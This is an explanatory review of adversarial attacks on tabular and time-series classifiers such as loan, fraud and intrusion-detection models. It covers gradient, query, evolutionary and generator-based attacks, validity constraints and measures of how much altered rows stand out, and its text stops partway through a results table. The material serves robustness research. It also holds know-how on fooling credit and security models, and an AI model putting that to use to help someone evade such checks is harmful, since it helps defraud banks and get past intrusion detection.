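# Adversarial perturbations of tabular and time-series data: how they are generated, and how well people and automated checks detect them

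## What an adversarial perturbation of structured data is

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model's output wrong. Researchers first studied these changes in photographs, where pixel changes too faint for people to see can make a model misidentify an animal. Models that use structured data, such as tables and time series, have the same weakness. In tabular data, each row is a record, such as a loan application, and each column is an attribute, such as the loan's amount, its duration or the applicant's age. A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a heart trace or a factory's hourly power use. Banks, hospitals and network operators rely on models of such data to score loans, support diagnoses and flag fraud or intrusions.

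Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, describe a typical scenario in which a bank's model recommends against a customer's loan, and the customer enters false information to mislead the model and get the loan. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, illustrate how small the change can be with a hypothetical fraud detector that lets a fraudulent payment through once its amount goes from 100 to 101 euros.

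A perturbation is adversarial only if it makes the model's answer wrong, and a changed answer isn't always wrong. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that if a record changes from "employed" to "unemployed" and the model then refuses the loan, the refusal is probably right, even though only one column has changed. Anybody can check that the correct answer for an altered photograph has stayed the same, but doing so for an altered loan record requires knowing whether the altered applicant would still have repaid. The usual definition compares the model's new answer with the original label, which assumes that the correct answer hasn't changed.

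The attacker makes these changes at prediction time, altering only the input record and not the trained model's parameters. Researchers call this evasion. In data poisoning, the attacker instead corrupts the training data, so that the model learns a wrong rule and may then err on records nobody has altered. Screening incoming records is the natural defence against evasion, but it does not correct a rule the model has already learned.

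### What the attacker wants and knows

An attacker may want one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any error (an untargeted attack). The two are equivalent on any given record if the model can only approve or refuse, though a loan applicant benefits only from a wrong approval. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of five attacks on eleven datasets, uses only untargeted attacks, so changing a good borrower's classification to bad counts as much as the reverse.

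Knowledge of the target model matters more. An attacker with white-box access has the model's structure and trained weights, and can therefore compute a gradient, which gives how fast the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is) rises or falls as each column's value changes. He and colleagues (2025) test only white-box attacks, partly because these show the worst case. But banks don't share their models' weights, and real attackers are more often in the black-box position, where they see at most the model's outputs.

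An attacker without access to the model's gradients can instead query the model repeatedly. If it returns a score, the attacker can change one column slightly, resubmit the record and use the change in score to estimate the gradient for that column. Zero-Order Optimisation (ZOO) works like this, but it needs a great many queries. If the model returns only a yes or a no, the attacker can start from a heavily altered record that already gets the wrong answer and move it closer to the original for as long as the answer stays wrong, as the Boundary Attack does. A limit on the number of queries can stop either kind of attack before it finishes.

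An attacker can also use a surrogate model. The attacker collects or invents records, gets labels for them, trains a model on them, attacks that model with full white-box access, and sends the resulting perturbations to the target. Ballet and colleagues, whose own method is white-box, cite earlier work in which Papernot and colleagues attacked online services this way, using synthetic records that the target labelled. The attack works only as far as errors transfer, which researchers measure as the share of perturbations fooling the surrogate that also fool the target.

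Even an attacker who knows everything about the target may benefit from a surrogate model if the target is tree-based. Tree-based models such as XGBoost do well on tables but don't supply the gradients that many attacks need, so *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) left them out of its experiments.

### Two problems and three distances

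Write x for the original row, y for its correct answer, f for the model and δ for the change. Attack software can look for the smallest change that flips the answer:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

Or it can take a perturbation budget ε as given and look for the most damaging change within it, L being the loss:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The literature calls methods with a budget bounded and smallest-change methods unbounded. (He and colleagues (2025) swap the labels in one sentence of their methods, against their own definitions.)

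The bars around δ stand for a distance, and the choice of distance determines what counts as "small". L0 is the number of columns that changed. L2 is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of each column's squared change. L∞ is the largest change in any single column.

Take an invented application, from a 30-year-old who wants 4,000 marks over 40 months, and an invented model. The columns first go onto a common scale from 0 to 1. Let the full ranges be 100 months, 20,000 marks and 100 years, so that the row becomes (0.40, 0.20, 0.30). The model computes

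score = 0.1 − 2 × duration − amount + 2 × age

and approves anything above zero. This applicant scores −0.3 and gets a refusal. The attacker has to find 0.3 from somewhere, and the cheapest place to find it depends on the distance. Each change below brings the score exactly to zero, so a hair more flips the answer.

| Distance to minimise | Duration | Amount | Age | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
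| L0 | −15 months | none | none | 1 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| L2 | −6.7 months | −667 marks | +6.7 years | 3 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| L∞ | −6 months | −1,200 marks | +6 years | 3 | 0.104 | 0.060 |

Changing the loan amount alone would not work, because a request for 4,000 marks would have to be cut by 6,000. The result would be a negative loan, which the definition of a distance does not rule out.

How the features are scaled matters as much as which distance measure is used. If the features were left in months, marks and years, the last change in the table would have an L2 distance of 1,200.03, nearly all of it from the amount, and changing someone's age by six years would add almost nothing.

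### From gradient to altered row

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, moves every column by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the row, and "sign" keeps only the sign of each component. With ε = 0.06, FGSM produces the last line of the table in one step.

The basic iterative method, BIM, starts at x₀ = x and takes many short steps of size α, working out the gradient afresh each time and clipping the result so that it stays within the budget:

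xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xᵢ), y)))

Projected gradient descent, PGD, starts instead from a random point within ε of the original and, after each step, projects the row back to the nearest point inside the budget, which helps it escape dead ends near the starting row:

x₀ = random point with ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε, then xᵢ₊₁ = project(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xᵢ), y)))

The Carlini-Wagner attack belongs to the smallest-change problem and folds the two aims, staying close and getting a wrong answer, into one sum:

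minimise ‖x′ − x‖ₚ + c · z(x′)

The subscript p indicates the distance measure, usually L2. The penalty z shrinks as the model's answer turns wrong. The constant c sets the penalty's weight relative to the distance, and the software tries a series of values for it. DeepFool, another smallest-change method, treats the model as linear near the row and moves the row directly to the boundary. On the invented model, it would give the middle line of the table.

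That model is linear, so its gradient has the same signs everywhere and repeating the FGSM step doesn't improve the attack. Real linear models behave the same way. On the German Credit data, He and colleagues (2024) report that FGSM and PGD both have a success rate of 80.73% against logistic regression. Against a small neural network, the rate is 76.56% for FGSM and 78.65% for PGD. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), which still tests its loan models with FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, reports a similar result. The accuracy of its ordinarily trained model falls from 82.6% to 80.6% under both FGSM and PGD.

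Success rates like these need careful interpretation. He and colleagues (2024) count a success whenever the model's answer on the altered row differs from the correct label, even if its original answer was already wrong. Their logistic regression classifies 80.5% of the unaltered German Credit test records correctly. An attack that flipped every answer would also correct the wrong ones, so it would score about 80.5%, and the reported figure probably means that nearly every answer flipped. Ballet and colleagues' FGSM attack on a neural network succeeded only 19.2% of the time on the same dataset. However, they dropped the unordered categories and treated whole numbers as continuous, and the two set-ups differ in other ways too, so the gap can't be attributed to the formula.

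The budget in the 2024 runs was 0.3 on the scaled columns. In the invented example, that would turn the application into a 10-month loan of minus 2,000 marks for a 60-year-old. For a linear model, one FGSM step shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 5ε. Far smaller budgets work on photographs because each of their many thousands of pixels adds a little to that sum. A loan form may have only twenty columns, so each has to move a long way.

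### A credit record, altered

German Credit is a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications with 20 columns, 7 of them whole numbers and 13 categories. Take an invented application of the same kind, and suppose that an attack flips the model's prediction by changing three columns:

| | Original | Altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (months) | 24 | 31.3 | +7.3 |
| Amount (marks) | 2,384 | 4,606 | +2,222 |
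| Age (years) | 64 | 58.6 | −5.4 |

Real attacks do produce fractions like these. In a diabetes record that He and colleagues (2024) attacked, DeepFool changed the patient's age from 24 to 32.69. A clerk might well question a loan duration of 31.3 months or an age of 58.6. Every genuine duration and age in the dataset is a whole number, so a one-line rule would reject the altered record without rejecting any genuine ones.

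Rounding would remove both fractions, though the attacker would then have to check that the rounded row still fools the model. The bank could still check the age against an identity card. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021), which reports attacks on models of the same dataset, lists age among the columns the attacker can't edit. The change to the amount is harder for the bank to notice. The amount has almost doubled, but 4,606 marks is an unremarkable sum, and a clerk who never saw the original has no reason to query it.

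People who check a loan application or a lab result usually have only one version in front of them, which weakens a common argument that tables are harder to tamper with unseen. He et al. (2024), for example, show an altered photograph of a koala next to an altered diabetes record and observe that the change in the record is easy to spot. That is true when the original record is alongside it. They didn't test the comparison on a panel of people.

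Methods built for images carry over badly to tables. Pixels share one scale and one meaning, and every whole number from 0 to 255 is valid, but table columns come in different types. Software commonly stores a category as a list of zeros and ones, so "car", out of three loan purposes, becomes (1, 0, 0). Changing each entry by 0.3 can give (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), which doesn't represent any purpose, and rounding turns it back into "car". This is consistent with He and colleagues (2024), who found that the attacks they tried mostly changed numerical columns and left categorical ones largely unchanged.

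Columns also depend on one another. In a criminal-justice dataset from the same experiments, DeepFool changed a man's age from 80 to 18 but left his age group at "greater than 45". A rule linking the two columns would catch that. Such rules can be hard for an attacker to obey because some are non-differentiable, so they have no slope to follow. *TabularBench* (2024), a robustness benchmark for tabular models, gives this as a reason ordinary gradient attacks fail to produce valid rows.

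A single time series is more like an image, since every reading has the same unit and range. But people plot series, and a plot can make a perturbation visible. Suppose a thermometer reads 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 20.1 degrees, and an FGSM step of 0.3 happens to alternate up and down. The altered readings are 20.3, 19.8, 20.5 and 19.8. Each is an ordinary temperature, but on a chart the smooth line now zigzags.

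## Generating altered table rows that obey the table's rules

An attacker whose altered rows have to pass simple checks, such as one that rejects a loan duration of 31.3 months, faces one more condition:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ obeys every rule in Ω

Ω is the table's list of validity constraints, which are the rules that every genuine record obeys. They take five common forms.

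| Constraint | Example of a rule | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed column | The applicant can't alter the age on file | Age 30 becomes 36 |
| Range | The loan amount lies between 250 and 20,000 marks | The amount becomes −2,000 |
| Whole numbers | Duration counts full months | 24 months become 31.3 |
| One active category | One loan purpose has the value 1 and the others have 0 | (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.7, 0.3, 0.3) |
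| Formula linking columns | Body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres | At 1.70 m, weight falls from 68 to 60 kg and the index stays at 23.5 |

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, tested attacks on four datasets with rules of these kinds. One dataset, LCLD, holds 1.2 million loans from the lender Lending Club, and the attacker can't change 19 of its columns because the lender controls them. In a dataset of web addresses, half of them phishing links, the hostname can't be longer than the full address, and an address with "http" in it must also have a slash. A dataset of network traffic, some of it from botnets (groups of hijacked computers), has 360 rules, including a maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes. The fourth dataset covers intensive-care patients and has about 30 rules.

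Dyrmishi and colleagues found 19 studies that explicitly enforce links between columns. In 14 of them, researchers wrote the rules by hand, and in the other five, they used software to extract the rules from the data. If a rule is missing, invalid rows pass as valid. Rules can also be so narrow that they exclude genuine rows. For example, Simonetto and colleagues limited each LCLD column to the range of values in the training data, so an honest applicant who asked for a larger loan than any in that data would break a rule.

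### Penalties, repairs and searches

Software can enforce the first four kinds of rule one column at a time. It sets the gradient to zero for a fixed column, clips a value back into its range, rounds it to a whole number, or gives a 1 to the category with the largest entry and a 0 to the rest. Formulas are harder to enforce because correcting one column can break the rule for another.

One option is to add a penalty to the loss. The software turns each rule ωᵢ into a function that equals zero when the row obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For a rule a ≤ b the function can be max(0, a − b), and for a = b it can be |a − b|. Constrained Projected Gradient Descent (CPGD) subtracts these penalties from the loss that ordinary PGD maximises:

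maximise L(f(x), y) − Σᵢ penalty(x, ωᵢ)

Each step must now move toward both a wrong answer from the model and a valid row, and these aims often conflict. The penalty also discourages violations without preventing them. If a row's total debt is one cent off the sum of its parts, the penalty is almost zero, but the row is still invalid.

Repair is stricter, since after a step the software recomputes every column that a formula determines. This is exact and takes little computation, but it only works for rules that set a column equal to a formula. For other logical rules, an attack can use a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses such an attack, called CaFA, for its tests on tables. CaFA first mines genuine rows for "denial constraints", each of which forbids a combination of values, such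 as an age of 18 together with the age group "greater than 45". It then alters the row with a version of PGD that treats each column according to its type. If the solver finds a broken rule, it lets some of the columns change and searches for values that comply.

A solver that moves a row back to valid values can also make the model classify it correctly again. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), an earlier paper from Simonetto's group, neither plain PGD nor PGD with a SAT solver produced any valid adversarial rows, however many iterations it ran.

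When columns clearly depend on one another but the attacker doesn't know the formula, the attacker can fit a regression model on genuine rows to predict the dependent column from the others, then overwrite that column with the prediction after each change. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a related method, ConAML, which attacks models of industrial control systems. It follows the gradient on the independent columns and adjusts the dependent ones linearly.

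The altered row follows the table's rules only as closely as the regression fits them. For example, a straight-line approximation to body mass index might be accurate for somebody who is 1.70 m tall and weighs 68 kg. If the attacker changes the height to 1.60 m, the approximation gives 26.3, while the true formula gives 26.6. A check with a loose tolerance would pass the row, but one that recomputed the index to a decimal place would not. Regression also predicts typical values, so if a borrower earns far more than most people of the same age and job, the prediction replaces that income with an average one, which may change the row more than the attacker intended.

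Evolutionary search works without gradients or differentiable formulas. MOEVA, the best-known example for tables, starts with a population of altered copies of one row, then combines and mutates them over many generations. It keeps the copies that do best on three measures: how wrong the model's answer is, how small the change is and how closely the row follows the rules. The method works on any model that returns class probabilities, but it's slow. Simonetto and colleagues ran it for 100 generations of 100 offspring, which means trying about 10,000 candidate rows for each record attacked.

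### One loan row, from step to repair

Take again the invented applicant, aged 30, who wants 4,000 marks over 40 months, and add a column for the monthly instalment. Without interest, the instalment must equal the amount divided by the duration, which is 100 marks here. On a scale with a full range of 1,000 marks, that becomes 0.10. Age is now a fixed column. Suppose that a new model computes

score = 0.4 − 2 × duration − amount − 3 × instalment + 2 × age

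and approves anything above zero. The gradient favours lower values in all three free columns, so an FGSM step of 0.06 lowers all three.

| | Original | Step of 0.06 | Same row, repaired | Step of 0.08, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (months) | 40 | 34 | 34 | 32 |
| Amount (marks) | 4,000 | 2,800 | 2,800 | 2,400 |
| Instalment (marks) | 100 | 40 | 82.35 | 75 |
| Age (years) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
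| Obeys the formula? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Score | −0.300 | +0.060 | −0.067 | +0.015 |
| Decision | refuse | approve | refuse | approve |

The model approves the row from the unconstrained step, but 34 payments of 40 marks would repay only 1,360 of the 2,800 marks. Half of the rise in the score came from the instalment column. Once the software recomputes that column, most of this gain disappears and the model refuses the loan again. The model approves no valid row within a budget of 0.06. With a budget of 0.08, the same procedure produces a valid row that the model approves.

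The approval may even be correct, since somebody who borrows 2,400 marks instead of 4,000 may well be a safer customer. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that only six of 53 studies explicitly tried to keep the right answer unchanged. They also point to CoEvA2, a credit-scoring attack whose developers, unusually for the field, measured success by how much money the bank lost.

### How invalid rows distort the results

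A study that ignored the instalment formula would count the second column of that table as a success. Suppose an attack alters 100 refused applications and the model then approves 60 of them, but only 5 of those 60 obey the rules. The study would report an attack success rate of 60%, but the rate would be 5% against a bank that checks applications against the rules.

Simonetto and colleagues therefore treat an invalid row as a failed attack. By this standard, LowProFool, which Ballet and colleagues introduced in 2019, succeeded on three records in total across 20 combinations of dataset and model, while CPGD succeeded on 132.

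Strict scoring can make a model look safer than it is if the attack ignores the rules, because nearly all the altered rows are rejected as invalid and the model's accuracy barely falls. *TabularBench* concludes that evaluations that ignore the constraints overestimate robustness. Among models with ordinary training, it found no relation between robustness to unconstrained attacks and robustness to constrained ones, so researchers can't correct an unconstrained result by lowering it by a standard amount.

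### Constrained Adaptive Attack

Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs a fast gradient attack on every record, then a slower evolutionary search on the records for which the gradient attack failed.

The first stage, CAPGD, is a modified version of CPGD that runs for ten iterations. It starts once from the original row and once from a random row within the budget, because a single starting point can leave the attack stuck among invalid rows. The first step size is twice the budget. At set checkpoints, CAPGD halves the step size if the loss rose in fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint, or if the best loss has stopped improving. Momentum carries part of each move into the next. After every move, CAPGD brings the row back within the budget and recomputes the columns defined by formulas.

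MOEVA is the second stage of CAA. CAA accepts a row from either stage only if the row obeys every rule, makes the model give a wrong answer, and stays within the perturbation budget, which was an L2 distance of 0.5 in the main experiments.

Simonetto and colleagues attacked only correctly classified records from the class where an error does harm, such as phishing links or refused loans. The table gives the percentage of records in that class that a model still classified correctly after each attack, for eight of the 20 combinations. The models are neural networks designed specifically for tables.

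| Dataset | Model | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing links | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| Phishing links | STG | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
| Loans (LCLD) | RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Loans (LCLD) | STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Botnet traffic | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Botnet traffic | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
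| Intensive care | TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care | STG | 77.6 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 |

Against some models, valid attacks work on nearly every record, but success depends heavily on the model. RLN and STG classify about the same share of unaltered loans correctly, yet CAA cuts that share to zero for RLN and by only about 13 points for STG.

The repair step made a large difference on the loan data (LCLD), where most of the rules linking columns are non-linear. CAPGD reduced TabNet's accuracy to 6.3% with the repair step, but only to 30.4% without it. Removing the step changed almost nothing on the phishing and intensive-care data, probably because few of the rules in those datasets are exact formulas.

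Combining the two attacks helps less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that CAA beat all existing attacks in 17 of 20 settings, but the detailed results show 14 outright wins, ties with MOEVA on all five botnet models, and one narrow loss to BF\*, an older method that treats possible rows as points on a graph and searches for a path to one the model misclassifies. CAA also never beat the better of its two stages by more than 6.8 percentage points. But an attacker doesn't know in advance which stage will work, and running the faster gradient stage first can save time. Against TabTransformer on the phishing data, CAA took 17 seconds and MOEVA took 75. On the botnet data, the gradient stage failed on every record, so CAA was slightly slower than MOEVA alone.

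A model that keeps high accuracy under CAA may still be vulnerable. When Simonetto and colleagues ran the evolutionary search for 1,000 generations instead of 100, the accuracy of two of the botnet models fell to zero, including RLN, which had kept 94.0% in the main test. The attack was also sometimes weaker with a larger perturbation budget. On the loans, STG kept 38.5% accuracy at a budget of 1 and 48.9% at a budget of 5. Every row allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so the search at the larger budget must have missed rows that would have fooled the model.

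*TabularBench*, from the same three researchers, adopted CAA as its standard attack and evaluated more than 200 models. Its results for undefended models on the first four datasets repeat those of the CAA paper almost exactly, so they aren't independent confirmation. The one large difference is for STG on the intensive-care data, where *TabularBench* reports 50.3% and the CAA paper reports 63.8%. VIME, in the neighbouring column, also has 50.3%, which suggests a copying error.

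The benchmark adds a fifth dataset, of harmless and malicious programs, with 24,222 columns. CAA hardly affected any model on it, and the largest fall was from 99% to 97%. *TabularBench* describes these models as completely robust, but also says the dataset is hard to attack because each rule involves so many columns. The result may therefore reflect a weak search as much as strong models.

The design has changed little since. A preliminary version, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), ran CPGD as a separate first stage. The 2024 paper dropped that stage because CAPGD succeeded on every record that CPGD did and on thousands more. In their 2025 review, Dyrmishi and colleagues found limited evidence that hybrid attacks such as CAA consistently outperform strong single methods.

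### Tree ensembles and query attacks

CAPGD needs a gradient, and tree-based models don't have a useful one. A decision tree sorts rows by thresholds, such as whether the loan amount exceeds 5,000 marks. Raising the amount from 4,800 to 4,801 crosses no threshold, so the score stays the same, but raising it to 5,001 may make the score jump. Random forests and XGBoost combine many trees, but their scores are still flat between thresholds. An attack such as ZOO, which estimates a gradient from tiny changes to the input, will usually measure zero.

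A tree model's score stays flat until a change crosses a threshold, so query attacks on trees have to make changes large enough to cross one. MOEVA does this through mutation. The Boundary Attack and its successor HopSkipJump need only the model's final answer, so flat scores don't stop them. Neither keeps a row valid unless someone adds rules. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an unconstrained HopSkipJump attack on network records pushed the code for a connection's state as high as 247,739, which corresponds to no state. A constrained version produced only real states and took little extra time. Cartella and colleagues had earlier added type checks to ZOO, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump for their fraud-detection experiments.

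The Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method, or A2PM, avoids gradients by copying patterns from genuine data. Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022), in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, designed it for network intrusion detection. For each class of traffic, the software records the lowest value m and the highest value M in every numerical column. To alter a value, it draws a random ratio r, normally between 0.1 and 0.3, and computes

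change = (M − m) × r

It adds or subtracts this amount and keeps the result between m and M. For example, if loan amounts ranged from 0 to 20,000 marks, a ratio of 0.1 would change a loan by 2,000 marks.

A second pattern handles categorical columns by replacing the values in several linked columns at once with a combination that already occurs in genuine rows of the same class. The user can lock some columns, such as the port and protocol of a network connection, so that the software picks only combinations compatible with them. A2PM repeats these changes over many rounds and stops when further rounds no longer cause more misclassifications.

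A2PM worked well against random forests on one dataset and less well on another. Before the attack, the forest recognised over 99% of the malicious connections in traffic from an office network. A single round of A2PM lowered its accuracy by about 33 percentage points and a neural network's by about 15. After 50 rounds, both had very low accuracy. On traffic from internet-connected devices, the forest's accuracy levelled off at about 86% when the attacker wanted malicious connections to pass as harmless.

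Vitorino and colleagues assessed realism by inspecting one randomly selected connection from each dataset. Two attacks from image research produced obvious nonsense, such as a single connection to ports 80 and 88 at once. The authors judged A2PM's versions to be valid, but their own figures for the office-network example cast doubt on this:

| | Original | After A2PM |
|---|---|---|
| Duration (microseconds) | 109,034,141 | 119,046,064 |
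| Mean gap between packets (microseconds) | 13,600,000 | 19,374,259 |
| Packets per second | 0.0825 | 0.0429 |

The original figures are consistent. A connection of 109 seconds at that rate has nine packets, and the eight gaps between them average 13.6 seconds. In the altered row, the duration and the rate imply about five packets, while the duration and the mean gap imply about seven. No real connection could produce all three numbers. A2PM had treated the numerical columns as independent. A check that recomputed the packet count would catch the row. *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) nevertheless relies on A2PM to generate realistic examples.

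### Generators that emit altered rows

An attacker can also train a second neural network to generate the altered rows. Most such attacks use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator takes an original row, random noise or both, and outputs a new row. The discriminator is trained to distinguish the generator's rows from real ones. For an attack, the training also rewards the generator when the target model gives a wrong answer. After training, the generator can alter a row in one pass, without a new search.

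This approach is among the oldest for tables. The earliest attack in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, IDSGAN from 2018, uses a GAN against intrusion detection systems. Like many later versions, it tries to alter only the columns that a malicious connection doesn't need in order to work. Another attack in the review trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 each time the altered row fools the model and 0 otherwise.

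A generator learns what genuine rows tend to look like, but not the exact rules they follow. A body mass index that is nearly right would pass the discriminator but fail a formula check. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite work by Stoian and colleagues in which up to 99% of the rows from ordinary table generators broke at least one constraint. One response has been to add a repair layer to the generator that corrects each row to satisfy linear rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues also compared several generators as attacks, and most of the GAN-based ones still did worse than the best gradient and search methods.

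### Which attacks researchers have tested under realistic rules

Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 took some account of whether their altered rows were feasible. Thirty-eight respected value types and ranges, 33 kept certain columns fixed and 28 dealt with links between columns, but only 13 did all three.

The 28 studies that dealt with links differ in how much they can guarantee. Of the 19 with explicit rules, most used projection and a few used penalties or solvers. If the rules are correct and complete, these methods can ensure that every accepted row is valid. Thirteen studies, some of which also had explicit rules, imitated genuine data, usually with a generator. Only 21 of the 61 attacks in the review have public code, so other researchers can't easily rerun the rest under stricter conditions.

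The review also corrects the CAA paper's claim that, apart from work by Simonetto's own group, no existing attack on tables supported relationships between columns. The review, which Simonetto and both CAA co-authors also co-wrote, lists several that did, going back to FENCE in 2019. FENCE groups related columns into families, and when it changes one column, it updates those that depend on it. The CAA paper took its botnet dataset from the researchers who developed FENCE.

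Papers from 2026 still differ in how they handle validity rules. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk models, states that a perturbation that breaks a rule produces an invalid financial record rather than a realistic adversarial example. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) runs five attacks on cybersecurity classifiers without enforcing any validity rules, and notes that some of the resulting records could never come from real traffic. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a simplified attack modelled on CAPGD and leaves a comparison with the full CAPGD and CAA to future work. It lets the attacker change every column, with budgets of up to 0.50 on standardised values, and states that the largest budgets may be unrealistic for some network features.

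## Measuring and reducing how much an altered row stands out

An altered row can satisfy every rule in the table and still look odd. A row for a 22-year-old applicant who has lived at 14 addresses breaks no rule about ranges or whole numbers, but a clerk might well question it. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to measure how much an altered row stands out, and some attacks use such a measure to select changes.

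All of these measures are proxies calculated from the data. Finding out whether people notice a change takes an experiment with human observers, and the results can easily differ from what the measures suggest. In the invented credit record described earlier, a clerk would question the age of 58.6 but not the amount. Measured by distance, the amount is the more visible change, because it moved by 0.11 on the earlier scales from 0 to 1, while the age moved by only 0.05.

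### Hiding changes in the columns an expert neglects

In designing LowProFool, Ballet and colleagues assumed that an expert reading a loan application mostly checks the columns that matter for the decision, such as income. If so, an attacker can avoid notice by changing columns that the expert neglects but the model still uses. In their example, an applicant gets the model to approve the loan by changing the number of pets instead of the salary.

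LowProFool represents the expert's attention by giving each column a weight. The weight depends on ρⱼ, the correlation between column j and the outcome:

vⱼ = |ρⱼ| / √(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …)

The attack then looks for a change r that solves

minimise L(f(x + r), t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖₂

Here t is the answer the attacker wants, so the loss L falls as the model's output gets closer to t. The symbol ⊙ means that each column's change is multiplied by its weight, and λ sets how strongly the sum penalizes changes to heavily weighted columns. The algorithm starts with no change, takes a small step down the gradient of this sum, clips every column to its range in the data, and repeats. It returns the version with the smallest weighted distance among those that flipped the model's answer.

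In an example with two columns, income might have a correlation of 0.48 with repayment, and years at the current address a correlation of 0.14. The square root in the formula is then 0.5, so the weights are 0.96 for income and 0.28 for years at the address. Both columns are scaled from 0 to 1, so a change of 1 means €100,000 of income or 50 years at the address. The applicant's score has to rise by 0.2, and it rises by twice the change in scaled income plus the change in scaled years.

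| Distance to minimise | Income | Years at address | Plain L2 | Weighted L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +€8,000 | +2.0 | 0.089 | 0.078 |
| Weighted | +€2,539 | +7.5 | 0.151 | 0.048 |

The weighted version makes a larger change overall but puts most of it into the address.

Experiments on four credit datasets followed the same pattern. LowProFool's changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's by plain distance, but 20% to 60% smaller by weighted distance. LowProFool fooled the model on 86% to 97% of records, and DeepFool on nearly all.

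LowProFool minimises the weighted distance and DeepFool doesn't, so LowProFool was likely to do better on that measure. The result matters to a bank only if its loan officers watch columns in proportion to their correlation with the outcome. Ballet and colleagues did not test this on experts. They chose correlation for its simplicity and accept that other definitions could model the expert. An officer might check whatever is easiest to verify, or notice values that don't fit together. If an attack raises a 25-year-old's time at one address from 20 years to more than 27, an officer could notice the contradiction even though that column has a low weight.

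Ballet and colleagues also compared each change with the distance from the original row to the most similar genuine row. On German Credit, the average weighted change was less than half that distance (0.039 against 0.091). On Australian Credit, it was nearly four times as large (0.21 against 0.055), so the altered application was typically further from the original than the most similar genuine application was.

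In a later test by He and colleagues, LowProFool raised the blood glucose in two diabetes records from below 90 to 199, one short of the level that indicates diabetes. The weights should protect this sort of column, but they only penalize changes to it rather than prevent them. If the model relies heavily on glucose, changing it may be the least penalized way to fool the model.

### Seven properties, four of them measured

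That test was part of the 2024 study in which He and colleagues proposed seven properties of an inconspicuous change:

| Property | What the change should do |
|---|---|
| Proximity | Stay close to the original row |
| Sparsity | Alter few columns |
| Deviation | Fit the statistical patterns of genuine data |
| Sensitivity | Avoid columns whose values normally vary little |
| Immutability | Leave columns such as race and sex alone |
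| Feasibility | Keep every value realistic |
| Feature interdependency | Keep linked columns consistent |

Immutability, feasibility and interdependency closely resemble validity constraints, and He and colleagues judged them by examining altered records. They measured the other four. Proximity is a distance such as L2 or L∞, and sparsity is L0, the number of altered columns. Deviation and sensitivity have their own formulas:

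deviation = √((x′ − x) V⁻¹ (x′ − x)ᵀ)

sensitivity = Σᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / SDᵢ

SDᵢ is the standard deviation of column i, roughly how far its values typically lie from their average. V is the covariance matrix, which records how much each column varies and how each pair of columns varies together. The deviation formula is called the Mahalanobis distance.

Deviation can reveal a mismatch between columns that the other three measures do not. Suppose that income and loan amount both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so people with higher incomes usually take larger loans. Raising both columns by 1 gives a deviation of 1.03. Raising income by 1 and lowering the loan by 1 gives 4.47, because that change goes against the usual pattern. Both changes alter two columns and have the same L2 distance (1.41) and sensitivity (2).

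However, this formula compares the altered row with its original, not with the rest of the data. Suppose an applicant's income is 1 below average and their loan is 1 above, which is already an unusual combination. If an attack moves both values to the average, the altered row is as typical as possible, but its deviation is still 4.47.

The measures also disagree about which attack is least conspicuous. These are the averages for attacks on a small neural network trained on German Credit:

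| Attack | Success | Columns changed | L2 | Largest single change (L∞) | Deviation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 4.4 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 1.14 |
| PGD | 78.6% | 4.3 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 1.11 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 62.0% | 4.7 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| DeepFool | 80.7% | 6.0 | 1.13 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 1.09 |

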